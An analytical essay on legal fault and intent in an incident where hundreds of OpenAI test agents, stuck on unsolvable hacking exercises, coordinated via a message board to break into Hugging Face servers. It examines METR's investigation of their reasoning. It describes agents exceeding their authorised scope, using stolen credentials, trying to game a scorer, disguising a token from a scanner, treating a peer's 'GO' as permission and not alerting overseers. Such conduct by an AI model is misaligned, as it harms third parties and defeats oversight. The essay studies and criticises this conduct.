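Hundreds of agents can together make a harm almost certain even if none of them is practically certain that its own conduct will cause it. The Code requires that certainty for knowledge.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 700 agents attack a company and each has a 1 per cent chance of forcing it to rebuild its machines. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

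1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

The company will almost certainly have to rebuild, but each agent can correctly believe that its own attack probably won't be the cause, so each is at most reckless about the rebuilding. The combined risk depends heavily on the assumption that the individual risks are independent. If the 1 per cent is the chance that the company has a particular alarm switched on, and any attack would set it off, then the 700 agents together run the same 1 per cent risk as one.

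An agent's recklessness is better judged by the risk its own conduct creates, which is 1 per cent, than by how much it adds to the total risk. If the other 699 are going to attack anyway, its attack adds only about nine in a million. But the same is true of every agent, and the company would still have to rebuild. The law doesn't usually excuse an arsonist just because somebody else's fire would have destroyed the house anyway.

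Alexander and Ferzan describe a similar case in which twenty people each fire a rifle at a victim in order to join a gang. They know that only one rifle holds a live round. Each shooter takes a 5 per cent risk of killing the victim, who is certain to die. Alexander and Ferzan argue that it should not matter which of them fired the live round, because they all made the same choice. On their theory, it would also not matter which July agent happened to do the damage. *AUDITA* separates whether an agent broke the rules from whether it contributed to the harm, so an agent that only broke the rules is held responsible for the breach but not for the outcome.

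Coordinators are in a different position because their conduct includes recruiting others. METR identifies two agents, JAN183411 and LILY, that assigned others to parts of the attack. With the invented figures, a coordinator that sent 300 agents would create a 95 per cent risk, and one that sent all 700 would come close to practical certainty. A coordinator that understood this would cause the damage knowingly, even though its recruits were only reckless.

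A developer that launches thousands of runs also makes a single decision about their combined risk. The near-certainty that some run will cause harm does not by itself make that decision wrong. A large building firm can be almost sure that someone will eventually die on one of its sites, but whether it is at fault depends on what it is building and how well it protects its workers.

### Can an agent withhold concern it never had?

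Alexander and Ferzan's theory is about people, and Walen notes that it assumes normal actors who control their choices. We don't call a landslide callous for showing no concern for the village below, and it is hard to see how an AI agent could show too little concern if it has no capacity for it.

The July agents did at least adjust their conduct to risks to others. When agent 53927 tried to force its computing environment to reset and never came back, others warned on the message board against repeating the experiment, and agents became much more cautious about resets. Another agent avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines after reasoning that this posed serious ethical risks, although it kept using stolen credentials. Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* describes a view, common among philosophers, that fault depends on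 how well a person's reasoning responds to reasons. On this view, sympathy is not essential, and an agent is at fault if it can take harm to others into account but gives harm to outsiders too little weight in deciding what to do.

A sceptic can argue that the agents were cautious about resets only because a crashed agent was a loss to the group's research. Recruiters also pressed other agents to sacrifice their own exercises when that was useful. The agent that spared Hugging Face's machines is harder to explain this way, but it is only one case. If the sceptic is right, the people who decided what the agents would give weight to are responsible for the shortfall. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* considers when an agent's attitude to risk is so unreasonable that its developers are reckless, and concludes that no general conditions can be given.

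### Deliberate entry

A more damaging objection is that "reckless" is too weak a word for the break-in itself. A courier who forces a latch means to open the gate. Agents that entered Hugging Face's servers on purpose, knowing that the owner had not agreed, also count as reckless, because the higher grades of fault include the lower ones, but the word leaves out their purpose and knowledge.

Antill's article describes a test for telling the difference. A fence around the victim usually stops a callous person, who has no need to reach her, but someone who needs to harm her to achieve a goal will find a way over it. The July agents behaved like the second person towards Hugging Face's servers. For example, when an automated scanner rejected files containing a token, one agent planned to disguise the token.

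Alexander and Ferzan could reply that the objection wrongly treats recklessness as a lesser fault. On their theory, entering a server on purpose for the sake of a test score shows very little concern for its owner, and purpose needs no separate grade of fault. That may be right about blame, but investigators choosing safeguards still need to know whether an agent sought out other people's servers or damaged them by accident.

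The charge of recklessness fits side effects, such as the rebuilding of Hugging Face's machines, much better. An agent was reckless about these harms if it saw that they were a real possibility and carried on for the sake of a score.

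## The view that law can assign intent without finding a mind

Recklessness depends on what an agent was aware of, and a sceptic will deny that an AI agent was aware of anything. Some legal writers think courts don't need to settle this. Judges already decide what people and companies intended without direct access to anyone's mind, for practical reasons such as enforcing bargains or making sure somebody pays for harm. On this view, judges can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for the same reasons, whether or not the agent is conscious, and without making it a legal person.

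In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay defend this position with examples from several areas of law. In a 1954 Virginia contract case, a man named Zehmer signed a paper selling his farm and later said it had been a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to take him seriously. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs, a person can intend a harm he did not want if he knew with substantial certainty that it would follow. Companies have no minds, but courts treat an employee's state of mind as the company's and so convict companies of crimes that require intent. American statutes also let software make binding contracts that no human has reviewed. The intent comes from the decision to use the software for that purpose.

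Imputation, in which a court assigns a state of mind to someone who never had it, supports the functional view much better than inference does. When a jury infers a person's intent from his conduct, it is still trying to find out what was in his mind. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952) to show that courts usually infer intent from circumstances. But the defendant in that case had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, believing that the Air Force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury acquit him on that ground, so his belief mattered even though his conduct was the same either way.

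### Five factors

Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional. The first two are how far the system chose its methods without human direction, and whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles. The others are whether its designers led people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and the field in which the developer or user deployed it. Use in medicine, finance or services for children would justify a lower threshold for finding intent.

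In a test of persistence, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while one thing after another failed. In fifty trials, the agent never drifted to a different goal, though it sometimes switched programming languages or gave up on getting the server to run.

The July agents clearly showed initiative and persistence. Reliance is irrelevant, because Hugging Face never relied on them for anything. Gervais and Nay don't weight the factors, so two judges could agree on all five and still reach different verdicts. They welcome some of this flexibility, because they want courts to be able to treat the same conduct as intentional in a tort case but not in a criminal trial.

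Gervais and Nay argue that a court can attribute intent to an AI system without in effect making it a legal person. They say attribution works for one legal purpose at a time, while personhood brings many rights and duties at once. Attribution also leaves a human or company responsible, and it doesn't allow the system to own property or sue. Their argument is convincing, because the law already makes owners pay for harm done by animals they know to be dangerous without treating those animals as legal persons.

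### Judging developers by what they built

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a method for tracing fault through an AI system to the people behind it. They compare it to Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but creditors could sue the master over the slave's business dealings. Three features of the system stand in for the elements of human fault: its goal-directedness (what its designers built or trained it to achieve) for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety design for care.

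For example, if a developer rewarded a system for getting around copyright protection, that would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. If the developer rewarded it for holding users' attention whatever the consequences, and foreseeable harm followed, that would suggest recklessness or negligence.

OpenAI's training had accidentally rewarded some unapproved ways of completing tasks. This is more like rewarding a system for getting attention by any means than rewarding it for infringement. The evidence about goals therefore suggests recklessness or negligence by OpenAI rather than intent.

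Mukherjee and Chang assess foresight by looking at what a model has absorbed from its training text and at any warnings in its logs. They would hold a developer responsible for knowing about risks that its own system identified. The July agents' reasoning contains such warnings, including the remark that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". But the agents wrote these warnings during the attack, so the warnings cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen when it restarted the tests. They are better evidence that OpenAI should have been monitoring the agents' reasoning in real time.

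For care, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring the agents' reasoning would have cost $20,000 and cut the chance of a break-in from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and that a break-in costs its victims $2 million. Monitoring would have prevented an expected loss of 0.04 × $2,000,000 = $80,000, four times its cost, so leaving it out was careless.

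Mukherjee and Chang find no fault when a reasonable developer could not have predicted the behaviour, the system gave no warning of it, and weak safeguards did not enable it. OpenAI would struggle to use this defence because agents had escaped before it restarted the tests.

The method works better for care than for intent. Mukherjee and Chang call a system's goals the "encoded, operational will of its human creators". This fits software that a company deliberately builds to fix prices, but the July agents tried to get a pass in ways their instructions ruled out. An agent's goals are weaker evidence of its developers' goals the further it departs from what they wanted.

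### What 700 agents knew between them

Mukherjee and Chang also draw on the doctrine of collective knowledge, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees knew different parts of the reporting rules, the bank knew them all. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies "compartmentalize knowledge" and remain responsible for acting on all of it.

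The same reasoning might seem to apply to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Suppose one agent knew whose credentials it was using, a second knew that the machines served real customers, and a third knew that the exercise covered only the supplied software. Together they would know that they were in an outsider's systems without permission, even if no single agent had worked this out.

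But the agents were not much like the bank. The bank had a legal duty to report and controlled how its employees shared information, so it was fair to hold it responsible for everything they knew. The agents formed no organisation that a court could fine, and OpenAI had meant each to work alone. The doctrine also has no obvious way to deal with mistakes. If some agents knew that the servers were real and others thought the servers were part of the exercise, the group would both know that the servers were real and believe that they weren't.

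None of this matters for purpose, because an agent that broke in as a means of passing had that purpose on its own.

The collective knowledge doctrine fits OpenAI itself better. The leaders responsible for its July response didn't know about the message board, but an internal team had seen an agent using it in May. Under the doctrine, the leaders' ignorance would not help the company. But on the published facts, its employees together knew of escapes from the sandbox, not of a coming attack on another company.

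A court could go further and count the agents' knowledge as the company's too, as if they were employees. OpenAI would then have known about the attack from the moment it began, although no human there did. American courts disagree about how far to take collective knowledge, which combines what different employees know, even when the employees are all human. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government combine innocent knowledge held by a contractor's different officials to prove that the contractor had knowingly made false claims.

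### Intent to enter and intent to damage

Whether the intrusion would count as a crime depends on which part of it the law requires someone to have intended. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, discusses the Act's offences of obtaining information, fraud and damage. The damage offence has three grades, which require different states of mind.

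| Offence | Required state of mind | Would a human who did what the agents did meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2): obtaining information | Intentional entry without permission | Yes, if he knew that he had no permission |
| (a)(4): fraud | Knowing entry without permission, with intent to defraud | Doubtful |
| (a)(5)(A): intentional damage | Knowingly sending a program or command, with intent to damage | Perhaps, for altering a code repository |
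| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intentional entry without permission, and recklessness about damage | Yes, if he caused damage and had recognised the risk |
| (a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Intentional entry without permission, and no state of mind about the damage | Yes, if he caused damage and loss |

The information offence is the easiest to prove because it requires neither damage nor malice. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* concludes that the models certainly sought to get into Hugging Face's systems deliberately, whatever one thinks about intent. Fraud is more doubtful. Many agents aimed to deceive the scorer, but that would have deceived OpenAI, and it is unclear whether a passing score counts as something of value. The damage offences require harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so the cost of investigating the break-in would not be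 enough alone.

The distinction between entry and damage decided a famous case about a program that spread out of control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, to expose weak security on computer networks. He designed it to spread quietly and to check whether a machine already had a copy. He worried that administrators would stop it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He underestimated how often these checks would happen, and the worm's copies overwhelmed computers around the country. A friend helped him send out instructions for stopping it, but the network was too clogged for them to arrive in time.

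In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris argued that the government had to prove he had intended the damage as well as the entry. The appeal court disagreed. It held that "intentionally", in the statute as it then stood, applied only to gaining access, and noted that Congress had removed earlier wording that repeated the mental requirement for the harm. The government therefore had to prove only that Morris had meant to enter the computers without permission. Congress later divided the damage offence into grades.

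Like Morris, a person who behaved as the July agents did would have intended to enter computers but perhaps not to damage anything. OpenAI's staff were not in that position. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company could be liable for reckless damage if it disables safeguards and leaves a route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage element of that offence. The entry must still be intentional, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers.

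Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* as guidance because the worm spread without further direction from its creator. But Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI used a sandbox to contain its agents. Cohen and colleagues also cite a case in which a car manufacturer's remote software update caused unintended damage, but the manufacturer had meant to send the update.

The doctrine of the innocent agent does not fill this gap either. Someone who sends a young child to steal is guilty of theft, and Mukherjee and Chang think an AI system fits the child's role perfectly. But the doctrine requires someone to have deliberately caused the act, and nobody sent the agents to Hugging Face. To find that OpenAI committed these offences, a court would therefore have to count the agents' intentional entry as the company's own. The Act also lets victims bring civil claims, but not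 for negligent software design.

British law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised, but does not require damage. Section 3 applies to someone who knows his act is unauthorised and either intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing it. A human who did what the agents did could commit both offences, but OpenAI's staff had authority to run tests on their own machines. Neither section clearly makes it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm, and Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be one.

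An agent's intent may affect whether its developer has to report an incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois. The only reporting category that might cover the intrusion requires, among other conditions, that a model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define if it depends on an agent's intentions. They would prefer developers to report incidents that reveal something new about the risks, which doesn't require determining intent.

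### The cases so far

A lawsuit in California may test how far a company is responsible for its agents' conduct. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September for allegedly breaking the state's anti-hacking law. The non-profit argues that OpenAI is "responsible for the conduct of its agents". It cites AB 316, a state law that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". Barring that defense does not by itself prove that OpenAI knowingly accessed another company's computers.

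The state's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, depends less on intent. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. In early December the European Commission was assessing both companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

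### Whose intention is it?

Attributing intentions to agents could give companies a new defence. Employers are usually liable for what employees do as part of their work, but not for what employees do on a "frolic", an excursion of their own. If the courier from the earlier examples takes the delivery van to the beach and hits a cyclist, his employer can argue that he was on a frolic. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies this idea to agents that drift from an authorised task. OpenAI could argue that its agents were on a frolic once they left the software they had been told to attack.

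An employee is usually on a frolic only if he does not mean to serve any purpose of his employer's. A court that adopted the functional view to avoid questions about an agent's mind would therefore still have to ask what the agent was trying to do. An agent that broke in to pass the exercise was arguably still working for OpenAI, but this is less clear for one that abandoned its exercise to gather access for the group. Yao also suggests strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, regardless of intent. Gervais and Nay would limit the frolic defence differently, because they think a company that gives an agent more freedom should bear more of the risk.

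Imputation might also punish people for intentions that nobody held. When a court convicts a company because an employee paid a bribe, it attributes the employee's intention to the company. If the sceptic is right that the agents had no intentions, a court would have none to attribute. It would have to invent one to find that OpenAI intentionally entered Hugging Face's servers, even though the company's staff had tried, however poorly, to contain the agents.

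Gervais and Nay accept much of this objection for criminal law. They reject attributing criminal intent directly to an AI system, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. Instead, they would ask whether its developers knowingly took an unjustifiable risk or deliberately avoided finding out how it behaves under stress. They also suggest new offences for creating such risks, even if no harm follows. These proposals are sensible, but they don't require the agent to have any intentions, so in criminal law the functional view ends up close to the view that only the developers had intentions.

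In civil cases, imputing intent is less troubling but often unnecessary. Gervais and Nay cite Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks. The law can hold such programs to a standard of reasonable behaviour. A company would pay when its agent's conduct fell below that standard, and the victim would not have to prove that the agent intended anything. Imputing intent makes the most difference where a statute requires intentional entry, as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does. But that Act also carries prison sentences, which make a fictional intention especially hard to justify.

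## What the agents knew and why they joined

A court would need a fictional intention less if it had good evidence of what the agents were trying to do. The models in the intrusion wrote out their reasoning before they acted, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This text may not show everything that influences a model, but it is the most direct record of what the July agents considered. METR's report of 26 August is the fullest outside study of that record.

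### How the investigators worked

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They and the company had agreed on seven questions, including how the agents reasoned and how that reasoning changed.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, records of what each agent thought and did, and soon had about 285. A check then showed that these covered only around 30 per cent of the activity. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had the board itself, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and found a likely author for nearly all of them.

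The investigators could not have read all the transcripts in six days, because most were extremely long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. METR warns that these reviewers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, a July agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change, and a reviewer suggested that this might be less worrying than it looked because other agents on the message board had approved it.

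A reviewer that sympathetic will probably understate what the agents knew. But the reviewers also rated passages by how important or interesting they were, so the published excerpts are likely more striking than the average transcript.

OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. The investigators could read what the agents wrote, but they had no access to the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They therefore could not change the instructions or the exercise to see whether the model would do the same again.

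### Out of scope and without permission

Agents often wrote that they or others were doing something outside the intended task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Another asked itself whether a powerful technique was ethical and in scope. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise.

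That last finding rests on only 10 to 30 transcripts, which the investigators chose at random from the set of 285 to save time. If one agent in ten had believed the attack was part of the exercise, a sample of 30 would include no such agent about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), and a sample of 10 about 35 per cent. The belief was therefore probably uncommon, but a few dozen of the roughly 700 attackers could have held it without the investigators noticing.

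Acting out of scope is also different from acting without permission. A courier who cuts through a garden after his employer told him to keep to main roads breaks his instructions, but he trespasses only if the owner has not agreed. OpenAI set the scope of the exercise, but only Hugging Face and its users could give permission to use their servers and data.

Some evidence suggests that agents understood this second point too. On 10 July, after an agent had posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board, others began requesting access to private datasets. A few got approval for some datasets. Others heard nothing, or wanted datasets that did not accept requests. The next morning an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return files, and many agents used it to download private datasets. An agent that requested access and then downloaded the data without getting an answer probably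 knew it lacked permission, although METR does not trace whether the same agents did both.

The most explicit passage comes from OpenAI. The agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" had just written, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". It had recognized that it was attacking a third party and that the token was leaked. "Arguably" leaves some room for doubt, but the *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and nothing in the passage suggests that this agent believed it had permission.

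Some agents were more confused and thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer, or the programs they were supposed to attack. PHASEONE[big], the coordinator that handed out hundreds of assignments, told another agent to look for such a connection, while noting that Hugging Face's systems were "likely" separate. METR could not work out why agents thought a connection was possible. An agent that believed there was one might not have seen Hugging Face as a complete outsider. It would still have had no reason to think that the company had agreed to a break-in, and its instructions ruled out that route.

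The evidence supports the conclusion that the agents whose reasoning is this explicit knew they lacked permission. Knowledge is also the most likely grade for most of the others, but nobody has shown it for each agent individually.

### What they hoped to find

The investigators had reviewers read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the peak hour for joining. The reviewers tagged every reason that an agent appeared to have:

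| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of past attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

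Agents had between three and four of these reasons on average. METR did not have time to check the tags carefully, so small differences between them mean little. The reviewers also chose a main reason for each agent. For about 60 per cent of agents, it was understanding the scorer or getting its code, and for about 30 per cent, it was finding solutions or other agents' records. Some of the second group may also have wanted the records for clues about the scorer.

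The agents focused more on how the test was marked than on the answers. Most of them already had a correct flag, so stealing one was pointless. A stolen method of attack would have been more useful, but many agents were confident that no valid method existed for their exercise.

The agents still had to make the flag look honestly earned. They expected the scorer to search their transcripts for the flag's first appearance. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its own flag, because they thought the scorer would then reject even a later capture that looked honest. They hoped Hugging Face had records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer made its decision.

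OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, and describes the models as trying to find or steal them. Which account is right hardly affects the grade of intent, because the agents had to get into Hugging Face's systems to find either the solutions or the scorer's code.

A greater difficulty is that many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. JAN183411, which first ran commands on a Hugging Face server and then became a coordinator, reasoned that even the records of failed attempts might contain "novel exploration" and that it could "help broader ecosystem". This is much less specific than a plan to break in and fetch a particular file. Still, someone who searches a stranger's desk in case it holds something useful opens the drawers on purpose. The evidence supports purpose for the entry more firmly than it supports any other grade, because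 the conclusion holds whichever of the seven reasons an agent had.

These 100 agents joined when the attack consisted mainly of getting servers to return files and credentials. Agents did not run their own commands on the servers until that afternoon. The tags therefore show why agents joined, but they are weaker evidence of what the agents intended once the attack had grown.

### Exercises that no model had solved

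The 198 never-solved exercises, which accounted for 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board, were only 22 per cent of the benchmark. If OpenAI counted each exercise once, an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

"Never solved" does not mean quite the same as "impossible". METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that agents cannot exploit 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs through the specified flaw. The share never solved may be lower, at 22 per cent, because models captured some of those flags by another route, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

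Agents with a workable exercise rarely appeared on the board, while those that were stuck went looking for another way to pass. This pattern fits the view that the break-in was a means of passing the exercise. Hostility towards Hugging Face, or a general taste for hacking, would not explain why the difficulty of the exercise mattered so much. A sceptic could still attribute the pattern to a habit, learned in training, of looking for workarounds when the normal route is blocked.

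OpenAI also found that the chance of an agent joining the message board and the attack could rise with the amount of reasoning it did. Some agents in these tests could reason for far longer than the company's public products allow. The effects of time, difficulty and reasoning are hard to separate, because an agent that runs for days has more time to come across a message board, and a hard exercise takes more reasoning than an easy one. The finding therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning made the agents less scrupulous.

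### How much the other agents mattered

Over 90 per cent of a group of 533 agents joined the attack, and all 533 had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began. According to METR, only about 20 per cent were taking part when an agent confirmed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, and some of those that joined later may have helped only briefly.

Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* compares the agents to people swept up in a mob. Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher who did not work on the investigation, told the site that he "was surprised by the degree of altruism between these agents".

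The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence of peer pressure than it appears. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so they would have tended to react to the same news in the same way even without influencing each other. They were also unrepresentative of the agents OpenAI had launched, which numbered at least in the tens of thousands. Only about 1,200 used the board, and most of these were stuck on their exercises and already looking for a way to cheat.

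The tags support this. Only 25 of the 100 agents joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour, and only 21 partly to help others. For most agents, the others probably mainly supplied a technique that worked. Some did feel drawn to the group, however. One agent thought it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself when others had deadlines, even though it had noticed that the task did not ask agents to help one another.

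The clearest case of one agent influencing another appears in OpenAI's blog post. An agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems stopped and wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It added that its instructions covered the assigned target and not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent called this "GO authorization" and carried on.

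OpenAI describes the agent as having forgotten its qualms, but it may instead have taken the message as permission. This would matter, because an agent that really believes it has permission does not know that it lacks it. METR gives this reading some support, noting that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. But the sender was another agent with no more right to Hugging Face's servers than the receiver had, so it could not give permission to use them. The receiver had also just worked out that its own instructions did not cover those servers.

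Other agents made a similar substitution. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), they sometimes asked one another what was allowed instead of alerting OpenAI. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that nobody on the board had posted a "HOLD", the group's signal to wait, and took this to mean it was free to see what the credentials opened. It should instead have considered whether the owner objected.

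### "Task impossible, peers doing it"

The agent that wrote these words had just acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope". Axios presents the agent's reasoning as the prevailing logic among the agents. It can be read as a justification, an excuse or an admission.

A justification is a claim that the act was right in the circumstances. As a justification, the line fails badly. Any pass on an impossible exercise would be false, so the right response is to stop and say that the exercise is impossible. The number of others taking part does not make the act right, since Hugging Face had not given them permission either.

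Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but argues for less blame. This is more plausible, because people make allowances for someone who gives in to group pressure. But the pressure here was slight by human standards. The law usually reserves a full excuse for people who act under a serious threat, and an agent that stopped would only have failed a test.

The excuse is stronger as a complaint about OpenAI. The company trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, then gave some of its agents exercises that they could not solve honestly. OpenAI now says that it rewards models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This sensible remedy implies that the earlier training did too little to encourage stopping. The developers therefore bear some of the blame, but that does not change what the agent knew.

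The line is most useful as an admission. The word "however" makes sense only if being out of scope counted against going on, so the agent had noticed the limit and given it some weight. The agent also wrote the line while deciding what to do, before anyone had accused it, so it is less likely to be an excuse made up afterwards. But the agent admitted only to noticing the limits of its task, not to any harm to Hugging Face.

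### How little they wrote about Hugging Face

None of the seven reasons in the table concerns the company the agents were attacking. The published excerpts often mention flags, scorers, credentials and other agents. Any doubts in them are usually about whether something is in scope or ethical in general, and seldom about what would happen to the servers' owners.

There are a few exceptions. The agent that waited for a "GO" was thinking about "real infrastructure harm", and the one that decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines had recognised a specific danger. Another described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach" and wondered whether it could notify somebody, but saw no user to tell. Only three to six agents in the whole set, including this one, considered alerting people, and none did.

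Other passages are harder to interpret. The agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" also wrote that it "could be risky", but did not specify whether the risk was to Hugging Face or to its own score. On 13 July, when the remaining agents were losing access to systems they had been using, one thought activity had probably overwhelmed a service and decided to wait until it recovered. METR's paraphrase does not identify the service. If it belonged to an outsider, the agent had thought of a harm the agents might be causing and treated it as a delay.

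The few published excerpts don't show the agents considering the damage to Hugging Face, but that could reflect the investigators' priorities as much as the agents'. Nobody seems to have looked for signs that the agents cared. METR ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, for behaviour such as deceiving people, evading security checks and helping other agents. None of the searches was for agents considering the damage, and none of the seven agreed questions covered it.

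The evidence therefore supports a lower grade of intent for the harm to the company than for the break-in. The agent that foresaw "real infrastructure harm" and went ahead was reckless about that harm, unless it believed that the "GO" had removed the danger. The agent that spared Hugging Face's machines took care to avoid one kind of damage, and would be reckless only about other kinds that it recognised. For the great majority of agents, nothing published shows that they thought about repairs, replaced credentials or lost working time. The evidence supports at most negligence for them, because a competent security tester would have expected a break-in to have those consequences.

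That could change without a new experiment, because OpenAI still has the transcripts. Searching them for passages about Hugging Face's staff, its users or the cost of cleaning up would show how many agents had considered these before carrying on.

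## What restraint and concealment show

Even if an agent wrote little about Hugging Face, what it refused to do there may show how much it cared about the company. What agents hid, and from whom, may also show what they knew.

### What the agents declined to do

One agent obtained a key to a service for managing Hugging Face's cloud machines. It noted that the key would let it reboot or delete running machines, that doing so was not part of its exercise, and that the ethical risks were huge. It held back, and as far as METR knows it never did either. But it kept exploring Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials.

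Another agent found email credentials in the Modal customer's program that the agents had taken over. It considered sending the owner of a private dataset one polite email explaining the research and asking for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), so it asked on the message board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148C vetoed the email as unwanted contact and advised getting the data only through Hugging Face, and the first agent complied.

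38148C was an unlikely agent to block the email. An agent of that name had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and the next morning it found how to make Hugging Face's servers return private files. METR believes that a name on the board usually refers to a single agent. The blocked email would at least have asked the owner for permission, although from a hijacked account.

A few agents refused to take part. One concluded that another agent was uploading malicious datasets and that it should stay away. OpenAI quotes an agent that saw others running commands on Hugging Face's machines and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but it doesn't describe what they did. In the message it quotes as an example, the agent only declines to join in.

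Nobody has published a count of the refusals, and METR didn't look for them in any of its twelve searches. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board never attacked Hugging Face, but some of those had finished before the attack began. Overall, METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

The 4 July outage makes the agents look much less careful. Agents in earlier runs used OpenAI's package service so heavily that it crashed, though perhaps none of their requests looked destructive on its own. The crash also hurt the agents, who lost their credentials and message board when OpenAI responded. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so it can't establish whether any agent foresaw the crash. Later agents had rules for sharing infrastructure, but one observed that many others were ignoring a request to wait and that a queue was probably overwhelmed.

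### Concern, self-interest or trained refusal

The restraint has at least three possible explanations. The agents may have cared about the victim, been protecting their own access, or learned in training to refuse conspicuously wrong acts.

If agents cared about the victim, they should have been most careful about the most harmful acts. The refusal to delete machines fits this well. The email veto does not, because a polite request would have harmed its recipient far less than the break-in harmed Hugging Face.

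Self-interest also explains why an agent would leave the machines alone, since deleting them would have cut off the systems the agents were searching and alerted the company's staff. Some agents held back for reasons like this. One considered keeping a method from the others until it had read the files it wanted, in case heavy use led the service to fix the flaw. JAN183411 asked the other agents to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, and one reasoned that it needed to respect this. But the agent with the key gave an ethical reason, and METR's paraphrase doesn't mention worry about losing access. Self-interest also poorly explains why some agents stayed out, because they gave up whatever they might have gained from the attack.

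Trained refusal best explains the email veto. Developers train models to recognise certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as social engineering or deleting production systems. We would therefore expect models to hold back from those acts even when the harm is small, but not when harm builds up from thousands of ordinary requests, as it did on 4 July.

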